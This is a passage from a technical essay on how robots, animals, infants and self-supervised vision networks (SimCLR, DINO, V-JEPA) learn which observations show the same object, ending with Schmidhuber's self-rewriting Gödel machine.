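*Autonomous Development of a Grounded Object Ontology by a Learning Robot* (Modayil and Kuipers, 2007) and the 2008 paper both report later experiments in which the robot built outlines of ten objects, including bins, chairs and a yoga ball, on five separate occasions each. The five outlines of each object were similar, so a strict limit on the distance between outlines gave classes that closely matched the individual objects. At larger distances, the three waste bins formed one group and the three ordinary chairs another. The same measure could therefore pick out individual objects or categories, depending on how much difference was allowed. It could not tell apart two chairs of the same model, because they have the same outline.

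The robot could also use what it had learned. It spent about ten minutes making random movements near a recycling bin and learned to turn, approach, back away and push. The experimenters then set it three tasks, and it succeeded in all ten runs of each. The hardest was to push the bin to a target 2 m away. It finished 9 cm from the target on average and took a little over four minutes. The robot represented such a goal by combining an outline with a place on the map, as in "the recycling bin in the centre of the room". Its object classes could therefore combine with other representations, as concepts do.

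The 2008 paper also has a rule for choosing which features can define a class. If *f*ₜ is the value of a feature at time *t*, and *d* measures the difference between two values, the feature qualifies if

*d*(*f*ₜ, *f*ₜ₊ₖ) ≈ 0 for every *k* > 0

along the path of one object. Outline passes this test. The object's distance and direction fail because they change as the robot moves. Here the path does the work that labelled pairs did in record linkage.

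But the rule only requires a feature to stay constant for one thing. To mark identity, the feature must also differ between things. A feature such as "less than ten metres wide" would pass for every object in the building. This did no harm in the experiments because Modayil and Kuipers had defined the small set of candidate features by hand. They thought it would be hard for a robot to discover a feature as useful as outline on its own.

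### Features that change slowly

Slowness learning deals with both halves at once. As *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* explains, the values that reach the eye change quickly, while the identity of the thing in view changes much more slowly. A learner can therefore look for features that change as slowly as possible. In a common version of the method, the learner chooses a feature *y* that minimises the average of

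(*y*ₜ₊₁ − *y*ₜ)²

while keeping the average of *y* at 0 and the average of *y*² at 1. The second condition rules out a feature like "less than ten metres wide", because a feature that never changes cannot meet it.

This can settle the case of the four sightings, in which colour, size and the invented property "miv" grouped the appearances equally well. Suppose that a learner watches a red thing for 100 frames and then a blue thing for 100 frames, and that whatever is in view switches between large and small every ten frames. Give each feature the value 1 or −1, so that each switch adds 4 to the sum of squares:

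| Feature | Switches in 199 steps | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1 | 0.02 |
| Size | 19 | 0.38 |
| Miv | 18 | 0.36 |

Colour changes by far the least, so the learner chooses it without any labelled frames. If the frames were shuffled, all three features would change about equally often, and the learner would again have no basis for choosing among them.

The method assumes that identity is among the slowest things to change. If the learner looked back and forth between the two things many times a minute while the daylight slowly faded, it would learn to detect the daylight.

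In *Unsupervised Natural Experience Rapidly Alters Invariant Object Representation in Visual Cortex* (2008), Nuo Li and James DiCarlo tested whether the brain learns this way. They recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, a region where many neurons respond to a particular object wherever it appears in view. An object appeared above or below the centre of the monkey's gaze, and the monkey moved its eyes to look at it. At only one of these two positions, the experimenters swapped the object for another while the eyes were moving.

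If neurons learn to treat images that follow each other as the same object, the swaps should lead them to match two different objects, and the recordings showed this. A neuron that at first responded more strongly to object A than to object B in both positions gradually lost this difference at the position with the swaps, but not at the other. The change was detectable in single neurons after an hour and grew with more exposure. The monkeys received no reward for treating the two objects as one.

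The result is good evidence that adult brains use time to maintain their sense of what counts as the same object. It doesn't show that infants first build that sense this way, an idea Li and DiCarlo offered as speculation. Experiments on newborn animals address that idea more directly.

### Chicks raised with a single object

Chicks can see and walk as soon as they hatch, so an experimenter can control everything they have ever looked at. They also stay close to the first object they see. The psychologist Justin Wood and his colleagues hatched eggs in darkness and used night-vision goggles to move each chick into its own chamber, where screens showed one virtual object. In the second week, they displayed this object on one screen and a different object on another, and measured which screen the chick stayed near.

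In the basic experiment, the object turned smoothly through 60 degrees at 24 images a second, which gave 72 different images. According to *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition*, most of the chicks could then recognise the object from viewpoints they had never seen.

Wood and his colleagues then changed the motion in several ways:

- They made the object rotate faster. The chicks recognised it only from viewpoints close to those they had seen, and the faster it turned, the less they generalised.
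- They made the object move without smooth transitions. The chicks became much worse at recognising colours, shapes and combinations of the two.
- They took one set of images and arranged it in two ways. Some chicks saw sequences in which each image showed the same object from a new angle, and these chicks learned to recognise the images. Others saw sequences that jumped from object to object. Most of these failed to recognise even familiar images after more than 100 hours of looking at them.

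These results fit slowness learning well, but one experiment fits it less neatly. The chicks in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* saw only three images, 15 degrees apart, which changed abruptly once a second. They still learned to recognise the object from new viewpoints, so smooth motion helps a great deal but is not necessary. I suspect the learning depends on which images follow each other. Here, all three showed the same object, and the chamber contained nothing else that the chick could have confused with it.

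Smooth motion isn't enough either. In the first experiment of *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, 11 chicks grew up with a normally shaded object and 12 with a line drawing of an object, both moving through 60 degrees. The chicks raised with the shaded object learned to recognise it, while the others performed at chance. A chick can use continuity to tell that two views belong together, but its brain still has to extract features that the views share, and line drawings apparently gave it too little information to do that.

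### Networks in the chicks' world

A neural network can receive almost the same experience as a chick. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* rebuilt the chambers in a video-game engine, recorded what a simulated chick would see while moving around, and trained networks on those images. It then compared the networks with data from 35 real chicks.

The networks learned to recognise the object across large changes of viewpoint from this very limited experience. Those that used time as a teaching signal, by learning to give similar descriptions to images close together in time, also tended to succeed and fail on the same viewpoints as the chicks. This shows that a general learning procedure with such a signal is enough for the task, but chicks may use a different one, since different mechanisms can fail on the same viewpoints.

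Other comparisons favour living learners over networks. In 2025, Vladislav Ayzenberg and colleagues reported in *Fast and Robust Visual Object Recognition in Young Children* that children as young as three could recognise sparse or distorted pictures shown for a tenth of a second. The networks they tested matched the children only after training on more examples of objects than a child could have seen. This doesn't conflict with the chick result, because the chicks' test involved one object seen from a different angle, while the children had to recognise many kinds of things. Researchers have also trained networks on footage from cameras worn by children.

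### What infants use to count objects

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that infants are born with a small body of "core knowledge" about objects, which includes the principles that an object holds together and that it moves along a connected path.

Infants can't report how many objects they think there are, so psychologists measure how long they look, which is usually longer when something is unexpected. In one experiment by Spelke and her colleagues, an object passed behind one screen and a similar object came out from behind a second screen, but nothing crossed the gap between the screens. Four-month-olds behaved as if there were two objects. The objects looked the same, so the infants must have used their paths to tell that there were two.

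In *Infants' Metaphysics* (1996), Fei Xu and Susan Carey tested whether infants could also count by kind. A toy, such as a duck, came out from one side of a screen and went back, then a different toy, such as a ball, did the same on the other side. When the screen came down, the infants saw either two toys or only one. Twelve-month-olds looked longer than usual at the single toy, which suggests that they expected two. Ten-month-olds did not, unless Xu and Carey had first let them see both toys at the same time.

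Xu and Carey concluded that young infants pick out objects by where they are and how they move, and only later by what kind of thing they are. The robot followed the same order, tracking objects before it had categories for them.

Teresa Wilcox (1999), in *Object Individuation*, found that some visible features work much earlier. An object went behind a screen and one that differed in a single feature came out. In some trials, the screen was too narrow to hide two objects at once. Infants who took the objects to be different should have found this surprising and looked longer, and Wilcox recorded the ages at which they did:

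| Feature that differed | Age at which infants used it |
|---|---|
| Shape | 4.5 months |
| Size | 4.5 months |
| Pattern | 7.5 months |
| Colour | 11.5 months |

A duck and a ball differ in shape, so the two studies seem to disagree by more than half a year. Wilcox and Renée Baillargeon attribute this to the tasks. In theirs, the infant only has to judge whether an event makes sense while it is happening. In Xu and Carey's, the infant has to remember what went behind the screen, work out how many things that was, and compare the number with a new scene. Someone who prefers Xu and Carey's account could reply that infants in the narrow-screen task might find it odd that a ball turned into a box, without counting two objects. Both sides can agree that infants succeed earliest when place and motion are enough to show how many objects there are.

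It is harder to tell whether continuity itself is innate. In 2003, Scott Johnson and colleagues tracked infants' eyes as they watched a ball move behind a screen and out again. Four-month-olds were worse than six-month-olds at looking ahead to where the ball would reappear. But after watching the ball travel for two minutes without a screen, they did about as well as the older infants. This suggests that experience teaches infants at least part of what Spelke attributes to core knowledge. A defender of her view can answer that the infants already had the principle and lacked only the skill to aim their eyes in time.

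The clearest evidence for innate knowledge comes from chicks. In *Object Permanence in Newborn Chicks Is Robust Against Opposing Evidence* (2024), Justin Wood, Spelke and their colleagues raised chicks in a virtual world where hidden objects always jumped to a different place. After seeing thousands of these jumps, the chicks still searched as though hidden objects stay where they are, just like chicks raised with normal events. A rule that survives so much contrary evidence is unlikely to come from experience after hatching, although the finding may not carry over to human infants.

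Kuipers's group at the University of Texas at Austin argues on its project page, *Bootstrap Learning of Foundational Representations*, that calling such knowledge innate only moves the problem, because the species must then have learned it through evolution. The group treated all learning as if one individual did it, and left open where evolution stops and development begins. Moving the problem can be enough for the designer of a seed AI, who can write in the rule that things move continuously, as Modayil and Kuipers did, without repeating the evolution that produced it in chicks.

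### Things that look exactly alike

Features learned while following an object can help to recognise it later, but only if it looks different from everything else. Santore and Shapiro (2004), in *Identifying Perceptually Indistinguishable Objects*, studied objects that look identical. For example, if a man posts a letter using a stamp from a drawer and finds an identical stamp there the next day, he knows at once that it is a different one, even though he can't tell from its appearance.

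To find out how people do it, John Santore and Stuart Shapiro tested 68 volunteers in a suite of rooms like those in a video game, as they report in *A Cognitive Robotics Approach to Identifying Perceptually Indistinguishable Objects* (2004). The volunteers counted identical glasses or moving robots, or followed a guide among others that looked the same, and described aloud what they were doing. Santore and Shapiro found four situations in which people had no difficulty, each with a looser version that takes a little reasoning:

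| Easy case | Conclusion | Looser version |
|---|---|---|
| Both are in view at once | Two things | One sees them in quick succession, too fast for one thing to have moved between the two places |
| Only one thing looks like this | Same thing | Only one thing *around here* looks like this |
| It can't move, and it is in the same place | Same thing | It can't move by itself, and nobody was there to move it |
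| One has watched it without a break | Same thing | It was out of sight for a moment and is where it should be |

The robot's tracks supply two kinds of evidence, simultaneous views and continuous viewing. Unlike these, place and uniqueness can identify a thing after a long gap, but they depend on beliefs that may be wrong. One volunteer followed the wrong robot because he had never seen two at once and assumed there was only one.

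The rule about place can also fail, because the person using it has to recognise the place. Some volunteers mistook one room for another that looked the same, and most of those who never noticed the mistake miscounted the glasses.

Kuipers and colleagues describe a solution to this problem that Kuipers and his student Patrick Beeson developed with robots in 2002. The robot first clustered its sensor images by resemblance, which grouped together different places that looked alike. It then built a map from its movements. Two places that look the same must be different if the same action leads to different results from each. The map labelled every image with its true place, and the robot used these labels to learn small distinguishing details that the clustering had missed. In two real environments, one of them an office corridor, it learned to recognise every place correctly from its sensors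 alone. The method works because the places do differ slightly, and the robot can find those differences once it knows which images to separate.

With truly identical things, there is nothing to find, and when none of the easy cases applies, Santore and Shapiro fall back on reasoning about time and distance. Suppose that a robot that travels at 1 metre a second leaves the agent's sight, and the agent later sees one just like it 20 m away by the shortest route:

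- After 10 seconds, the first robot could have covered only 10 m, so this must be a different one.
- After 25 seconds, it could have arrived. If the agent knows of no other lookalike that could have reached the spot, it concludes that this is the same robot.
- If another lookalike could also have got there, the agent considers where each was heading. If only the first was heading this way, it is the same robot, and if both were, the agent can't tell. If the first was heading elsewhere, the agent assumes that this is a different one.
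- After ten minutes, the first robot could be almost anywhere, so again the agent can't tell.

The agent also concludes that the two robots are different if they move at different speeds, or if the first one's purpose would have kept it away. The method assumes that each robot moves at a constant speed, and if the agent doesn't know that speed, it can't decide whether they are the same robot.

Santore and Shapiro had programmed most of this into a simulated robot by the time of the second paper, but neither paper reports how well it did compared with the volunteers. They designed it to fail in the same situations as people. In one of their examples, a woman at a party puts her glass down on a counter and comes back to find several that look like it. If the room had been empty, she could have identified her glass by its position. But any guest could have moved it, and sometimes she can't tell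 which glass is hers.

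## Image networks that are told which pictures show the same thing

The robot and the chicks got matching views of a thing by watching it over time. A still photograph offers only one view, so researchers make a second. They cut two different parts out of the photograph, change the colours of each, and train a neural network to give similar outputs for both. This is the main form of self-supervised learning for images. The designers supply one rule for all pictures, that two altered copies of the same picture show the same thing, and nobody labels pictures individually. The rule gives the network its first groups, so premise 4 of the circularity is false.

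### Pulling pairs together and pushing others apart

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced a method called SimCLR. It takes a batch of *N* pictures, makes two altered copies of each, and turns every copy into a list of 128 numbers. It then adjusts the network so that each copy's partner stands out from the other 2*N* − 2 copies. For a copy *i* and its partner *j*, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

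ℓᵢⱼ = −log [ exp(sim(**z**ᵢ, **z**ⱼ)/τ) ÷ Σₖ exp(sim(**z**ᵢ, **z**ₖ)/τ) ]

- **z**ᵢ is the network's output for copy *i*.
- sim is the cosine similarity of two outputs. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
- τ is the temperature. A lower value makes differences in similarity count for more.
- The sum runs over every copy in the batch except *i* itself.

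Suppose copies *i* and *j* come from a photograph of a pawn, and τ is 0.5. To keep the sum short, the batch has only one copy each of two pictures other than these.

| Compared with copy *i* | Similarity | Similarity ÷ τ | exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pawn's other copy | 0.8 | 1.6 | 4.95 |
| A butterfly | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.82 |
| A chair | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.67 |

The partner's share of the total is 4.95 ÷ 7.44, or 0.665, and the loss is −log 0.665, or 0.41. If training lowers the butterfly's similarity to −0.2, the loss falls to 0.24.

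Some pictures labelled "different" belong to the same category. ImageNet, the collection that Chen and colleagues used, has 1,000 categories, so each picture in a batch of 4,096 has about four others from its own category. SimCLR pushes their outputs apart too. The trained network still gives similar outputs for pictures of the same category, probably because the features that survive the alterations are similar across a category. When Chen and colleagues used category labels to train a simple classifier on top of the network, it chose the right category for 76.5% of test pictures. This matched the accuracy of a standard network trained with labels throughout, but SimCLR needed a much larger network.

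### Why not give every picture the same output?

Without the terms for other pictures, the loss would reward only agreement. A network could then achieve perfect agreement by giving the same output for every picture, without learning anything. Researchers call this collapse. The robot's test for a good feature had the same flaw, which let "less than ten metres wide" pass. SimCLR's loss penalises collapse. In the example, collapse would make all three similarities 1, so the partner's share would be a third and the loss would rise to 1.10.

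DINO, a family of methods from Meta, avoids collapse without pushing the representations of different pictures apart. It uses two networks of the same design, a student and a teacher. Both assign probabilities to a fixed set of clusters, and the student learns to match the teacher's output for a different crop of the same picture. The teacher's weights are a slow running average of the student's, so the target changes gradually.

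The two networks could still collapse together, either by putting every picture in one cluster or by spreading every picture evenly over all of them. In the original DINO of 2021, Mathilde Caron and colleagues countered the first by subtracting the teacher's average output, so that no cluster could dominate, and the second by sharpening what remained, so that the teacher had to favour a few clusters. Later versions balance the clusters more directly. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (2026) describes a step that gives every cluster an equal share of the batch. With four pictures and two clusters, each cluster receives two pictures' worth. This builds in another assumption, that what the pictures show divides fairly evenly.

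### The alterations say what does not matter

The choice of alterations would settle the four sightings, in which colour, size and "miv" fitted equally well. If the program shrinks a picture of the large red thing and labels the result as the same thing, it pairs large red with small red, and only the grouping by colour still fits. Changing the colour instead leaves only the grouping by size. Whoever chooses the alterations therefore specifies by hand which differences the network should ignore.

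Chen and colleagues tested seven kinds of alteration, including cropping, rotation, blurring and colour distortion, alone and in pairs. No single alteration produced good features, even though the network could match the copies almost perfectly. Cropping combined with colour distortion worked best. The researchers suspected that with cropping alone, the network matched the copies just by their mix of colours, which is usually similar in two crops of one photograph. If so, the network resembled Yudkowsky's AI that passed the test for "five" by timing its own processing.

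They also varied the strength of the colour distortion, and compared SimCLR with a network trained on labels:

| Strength of colour distortion | SimCLR | Trained on labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 59.6% | 77.0% |
| 1/4 | 61.0% | 76.7% |
| 1/2 | 62.6% | 76.5% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 75.7% |

Stronger distortion helped only SimCLR, the network trained without labels. Labels already teach a network that a red car and a blue car are both cars, but SimCLR can learn this only from the distorted pictures.

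A network that ignores colour does worse at tasks that depend on it. In *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning* (2021), Tete Xiao and colleagues trained a network with several outputs, each of which ignored all but one of the alterations. An output sensitive to colour improved the network's recognition of bird species, which often differ in plumage. Ignoring colour can help with one task and harm another on the same pictures. *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021) applied SimCLR to images of the northern lights. Colour distortion made classification somewhat better but made the features worse for clustering and other tasks, so the researchers left it out.

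### What the pairs can recover

Francesco Locatello, whose impossibility theorem concerned separate, unlabelled pictures, is also an author of a theorem about what altered pairs add. Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, divide the factors behind a picture into content, **c**, which the alterations never change, and style, **s**, which they may change. Their theorem for ordinary networks assumes that:

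- a smooth, reversible process produces each picture from **c** and **s**, which vary continuously over all their possible combinations
- every style factor has some chance of changing, though not necessarily on its own
- the learner knows how many content factors there are, has unlimited pairs, and finds the best possible network *g*

Here, "best" means that *g* minimises

E‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x̃*)‖² − *H*(*g*(*x*))

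The first term is the average squared difference between the outputs for a picture *x* and its altered copy *x̃*. The second, *H*, is the entropy of the outputs, which is greatest when they spread evenly over the range the network can produce. By the theorem, *g*(*x*) is then a one-to-one function of **c**, so it contains all the information about the content and nothing else.

The proof has two main steps. If *g* depended on style, its outputs would differ whenever an alteration changed that style, so the first term could not reach zero. If *g* discarded part of the content, its outputs could not spread out as evenly as possible, so the second term could not reach its best value. A constant output fails for the same reason. When SimCLR uses many other pictures for comparison, the terms for those pictures have roughly the same effect as *H*.

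Unlike the impossibility theorem, this theorem allows the factors to depend on each other. But it shows only that the content can be recovered as a block, so if colour and outline are both content, each number in the output may mix the two.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested their theory on computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, such as teapots, hares and dragons. They trained networks using different alterations of the pictures and measured how well one could predict each property from a network's output. In the last three columns, 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means none.

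| Alteration | Kind of object | Object's position | Object's colour | Background colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 42% correct | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 14% correct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 33% correct | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 100% correct | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the network learned the background colour perfectly and nothing about the object. It identified the object 14% of the time, the same as guessing among seven kinds. This is the colour shortcut that Chen and colleagues suspected. The result is consistent with the theorem, since the crops left the background colour unchanged.

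Real alterations also fit the assumptions badly. Shifting a crop changes where the object appears, so cropping should have removed information about position, yet the combination in the last row kept much of it. The researchers concluded that it can be hard to design alterations that preserve one chosen property. Standard settings make the problem worse. In *When Does Contrastive Visual Representation Learning Work?* (2021), a crop may cover as little as 8% of the picture, so one crop can show a horse's head and the other only grass, and the program still labels them as the same thing.

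### DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2

In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) scaled the method up to a network with seven billion adjustable weights. They trained it on 1.689 billion images that, according to *UltraBench 2* (2026), came from public Instagram posts. They then froze the network and used labels only to train smaller components on top of it. The resulting systems beat specialised ones at finding objects in a picture and at marking which pixels belong to each category. On the second task, the average overlap between predicted and true regions (mIoU) was 63.0%.

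A vision transformer, the kind of network that DINOv3 uses, cuts a picture into small square patches and produces an output for each patch as well as one for the whole picture. Scaling up created a new problem in long training runs, where the output for the whole picture kept improving but the patch outputs got worse. *How to Build Robust, Scalable Models for GSV-Based Indicators in Neighborhood Research* (2026) describes this as patches collapsing into similar outputs. The training pairs only indicate that two crops belong together, and a network can learn to match them while losing information about where things are in the picture.

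The remedy, Gram anchoring, measures how similar each pair of patches is in an earlier version of the network, when the patches were still distinct, and trains the new network to keep those similarities. This repaired the patch outputs. In tests on a small network, *CODI* (2026) scored 1.2 points of mIoU higher than Gram anchoring when both started from the same DINOv2 network, and 2.9 points higher when trained from scratch.

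*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), also from Meta, drops the rule about altered copies. It hides parts of video clips and trains a network to predict its own description of the hidden parts from the visible ones. Predicting a description instead of pixels lets the network ignore unpredictable details, such as the position of every blade of grass. But the network could also make the task trivial by giving everything the same description. To prevent this, a slowly changing average of the network provides the targets, as DINO's teacher does, and the prediction error never adjusts the targets directly. *LeVJEPA* (2026) aims to train video models without such heuristics.

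Prediction needs fewer hand-chosen alterations, and *CascadeJEPA* (2026) observes that predictive methods often manage with light ones, while methods based on agreement typically rely on strong ones. Designers still shape what the network learns by choosing its data. Assran and colleagues used more than a million hours of video, and from the largest source they selected scenes resembling those in four existing collections of human activity videos. In one comparison, this selection raised average accuracy by 1.4 points.

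The researchers then froze the video network and trained a second one on less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings to predict the results of actions. With this system, robot arms in two laboratories could pick up and place unfamiliar objects. For each task, people supplied pictures of the goal, and the system searched for actions whose predicted result matched them. The system was trained without data from those laboratories or rewards for success.

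### Do the networks know which patches belong together?

Nobody tells DINO where one object ends and the next begins. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether its networks work this out anyway. They took the outputs **x** and **y** for two patches of a picture and calculated

score = σ(**x**ᵀ*W***y** + *b*)

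where σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. This is a probe, a small model that reads information out of a frozen network. The researchers fitted the table of weights *W* and the number *b* on pictures in which people had outlined every object, so that pairs from one object score near 1 and other pairs near 0.

Always answering "different" would be right for 72.6% of pairs. The best accuracy for each network was:

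| Network | Trained to | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | match altered copies | 90.2% |
| Supervised | name the category | 84.2% |
| CLIP | match pictures with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE | fill in missing pixels | 76.3% |

All four networks are vision transformers, so their differences come mainly from training. A probe that added the two outputs' features instead of multiplying them did much worse, which suggests the information lies in how two patches relate.

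To test whether DINOv2 uses this information, Li and colleagues isolated the part of each patch's output that the probe reads and shuffled it among the patches. They then retrained the components that mark out regions. The score for separating individual objects fell by about a fifth, from 35.1% to 28.2%, and the score for categories fell from 44.1% to 39.2%. The network also became worse at DINO's own training task. The researchers do not claim to have shown that binding causes good performance, since the probe may not separate binding cleanly from other features.

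The 90% accuracy also overstates how well the probe works, because two patches of one object are usually close together. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) measured how the probe's answers change with distance. In DINOv3, the average probability the probe gave to a true pair fell from 0.69 for near neighbours to 0.44 for patches more than 15 apart. In another test, the probe recognised 97.5% of the true pairs on small objects but only 61.6% on the largest. It was also 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same category than two of different categories. A simple comparison of the patches' features showed about half that gap, so the signal itself partly tracks category.

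*Objects as Addresses* (2026) controls for the distance between patches. For every pair of patches on one zebra, it includes a pair on two different zebras with the same distance and direction between them. Before this matching, distance alone ranked a same-zebra pair above a different-zebra pair 79% of the time. After it, distance did no better than chance. Comparing the patches' ordinary outputs ranked the pairs correctly only 55% to 63% of the time across eight networks. But a few of the networks' attention heads, which determine which other patches each patch takes information from, ranked them correctly 62% to 81% of the time.

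These heads distinguish individuals by location. The patches of one zebra all tend to take information from one region of the picture, and the patches of another zebra from a different region. When the researchers pasted two identical copies of a zebra into a picture, each copy had its own region, and when they moved one copy, its region moved too. Location can therefore distinguish two things that look identical, as it did for Santore and Shapiro's volunteers when they could see both together.

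Continuous outlines also contribute to binding. *I Walk the Line* (Tartaglini and Lepori, 2026) used pictures of two identical blobs. Probes did better on whole blobs than on blobs with rotated or rearranged patches, which broke the outline. Some attention heads responded when an outline ran smoothly from one patch to the next, and disabling the five most sensitive heads often harmed binding more for whole blobs than for scrambled ones. Probes still performed well above chance on scrambled blobs, so the outline is only one of several cues.

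All these tests concern objects within a single picture. Each training pair also comes from a single picture, so DINO isn't trained to recognize that photographs of the e2 pawn from the side and from above show the same pawn. If the network gives them similar outputs, it will probably give the d2 pawn a similar output too.

### Networks that see what one child saw

The Instagram photographs used to train DINOv3 don't represent well what a child sees, because people chose each subject, aimed the camera and decided the result was worth sharing. Several groups have instead used video from small cameras on children's heads, where objects are often blurred, half out of view or partly hidden by a hand.

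In *Grounded Language Acquisition Through the Eyes and Ears of a Single Child* (2024), Wai Keen Vong and colleagues used 61 hours of video from one child's camera, recorded when the child was 6 to 25 months old. They treated a video frame and the words spoken at that moment as a matching pair, and trained a network with a contrastive loss like SimCLR's. When given a word and four frames from the child's recordings, the network chose the right frame about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. With pictures of new objects on a plain background, it was right only about 35% of the time.

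The network learned which sights go with "ball" or "cat" without built-in knowledge of objects or grammar. But it received speech that people had already transcribed into written words, while a child has to find the words in a stream of sound. The test also covered only words for visible things.

In *Learning High-Level Visual Representations from a Child's Perspective Without Strong Inductive Biases* (2024), Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of video from one child, without any words. Their best networks reached on average 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. These networks learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects. Other networks, trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture, got the rough outline and colour right but not the details. Recordings from two other children gave similar results.

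The word "strong" in the study's title matters because DINO was among the training methods, so some of the networks started with hand-chosen alterations. The study shows that those networks needed no special machinery for objects, space or people.

*The BabyView Dataset* (2024), by Bria Long and colleagues, collected 493 hours of higher-resolution video from many children. Networks improved as they trained on more of it, but they still did worse than networks trained on curated pictures, especially in vision. A child also gets information that the video lacks, for example by picking up a cup and turning it round to see whether it is still the same cup.

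### Can a network learn "same" itself?

A network can correctly group pictures of the same thing without having a concept of sameness. A person with that concept can apply it to shapes, sounds or lines of code they have never encountered. Matthew Ricci of Brown University described whether two things are the same as the simplest question about an image that has nothing to do with its features. Two red circles are the same, and so are two blue triangles, although the pairs share no colour or shape.

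Nautilus' *Same or Different?* (2021) traces the dispute over image networks. In 2018, Ricci, Junkyung Kim and Thomas Serre trained networks to say whether two irregular outlines were identical. The networks were right up to 75% of the time on new examples, but their accuracy fell steeply when the shapes were larger or further apart. In 2020, Christina Funke and Judy Borowski got above 90% with a network of 50 layers instead of six, but they had tested it only on the same kind of picture. The following year, Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers found that drawing the outlines two pixels thick instead of one often reduced a nearly perfect network to little better than chance.

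Puebla concluded that such networks were very unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. Funke agreed that they had not yet generalised but warned against saying they never could. Adam Santoro of DeepMind similarly noted that networks can in principle approximate any function, so researchers have to find the conditions under which they learn this one.

Later results favour Funke and Santoro. In *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023), Alexa Tartaglini and colleagues took networks already trained on large collections of pictures and trained them further on same and different pairs. Some vision transformers were then almost perfectly accurate on kinds of picture that were not in the further training. Training on plain shapes without colour or texture generalised best, presumably because it left the fewest other features to rely on.

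A harder task is to judge whether two *pairs* show the same relation. For example, a pair of identical cups matches a pair of identical shoes, because both pairs are "same". *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites work from 2023 in which ordinary networks learned to do this and could do it with new items, but only when each item was represented as a pattern of many numbers. If each item has its own input instead, a new item uses a connection that training never adjusted. The learner therefore still depends on how its designers present the input.

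A network that can learn the relation does not necessarily use it by default. *Relational Visual Similarity* (Nguyen, Mo and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard measures of image similarity, including CLIP, respond to shared colour, shape and category but miss more abstract likenesses, such as that between two series of pictures that each show something changing over time. One would expect this, because their training never rewarded them for detecting such likenesses.

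*Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) tests whether models that handle both pictures and text match pictures by their objects or by the relation between those objects. Suppose the sample shows a red, a blue and a red object. One answer repeats some of these objects in a different arrangement, while the other has new colours in the same arrangement, such as green, yellow, green. Colour and size can each follow five such patterns, which gives 25 relations, all of which can be tested with two to 20 objects in a picture.

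Ricci also asked for networks to learn the relation from a few examples, as children do. Pretraining on millions of pictures does not provide this. *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation* (2025), by Max Gupta and colleagues, partly achieves it. They trained the older kind of network that had failed in the earlier studies on many small tasks instead of one large one, rewarding it for learning each new task quickly. The networks then generalised to new versions of the relation. But every task was about "same" and "different", because the researchers already had the concept and wanted the network to learn it, much as Yudkowsky's programmers would have designed the gates to teach "five".

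## Systems that rewrite themselves, and what they start with

Gupta and colleagues chose the concept, wrote the tasks and decided how the network would learn. A seed AI is supposed to make such decisions itself, including how to redesign its own program. Nobody has built a system that makes all of them, but several designs rewrite part of themselves. They start from very different cores. One requires axioms and a goal. Another started with a few commands and a world already divided into objects. The most recent designs start with a language model trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

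### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed formulas that refer to themselves. At the start, one part of the program deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning method, while another searches for proofs.

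The designers have to write axioms for these proofs to use. The axioms describe:

- **the hardware:** how each instruction changes the machine's memory
- **the program:** the exact code the machine starts with, including the proof searcher
- **the goal:** a formula for utility, usually the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, which takes account of the cost of computing
- **the environment:** whatever the designers know about how the world reacts to the machine's outputs
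- **mathematics:** the usual rules of arithmetic, probability and logic

The searcher runs short programs that generate proofs and propose new code. It looks for a proof that, at some moment in the near future,

*u*(switch to the new code) > *u*(keep the present code)

where *u* is the expected utility. When it finds one, it checks that there is still time to act and runs the new code, which may change anything, including the searcher and the axioms.

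The right-hand side covers everything the present code might do later, such as finding a better rewrite. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than waiting, which rules out changes that only look good at the time. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility. For example, it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the moment it takes to install the faster version.

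Some useful rewrites have no proof, because any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Others have proofs that the machine can't find in time. The searcher gives shorter proof-generating programs more of its time. If there are 50 possible instructions, a particular program of ten instructions gets about one step in every 50¹⁰ (roughly 10¹⁷) steps. At a billion steps a second, that is one step every three years. Schmidhuber points out that the machine could replace the searcher with a faster one, but it would have to use the slow one to find the proof that justifies the change.

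Replacing the searcher raises a further problem, because the machine needs grounds for relying on what the new searcher will prove. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb implies that no consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can prove that everything it proves is true. So the machine can't justify switching to a successor with the same axioms just by proving that everything the successor proves will be true.

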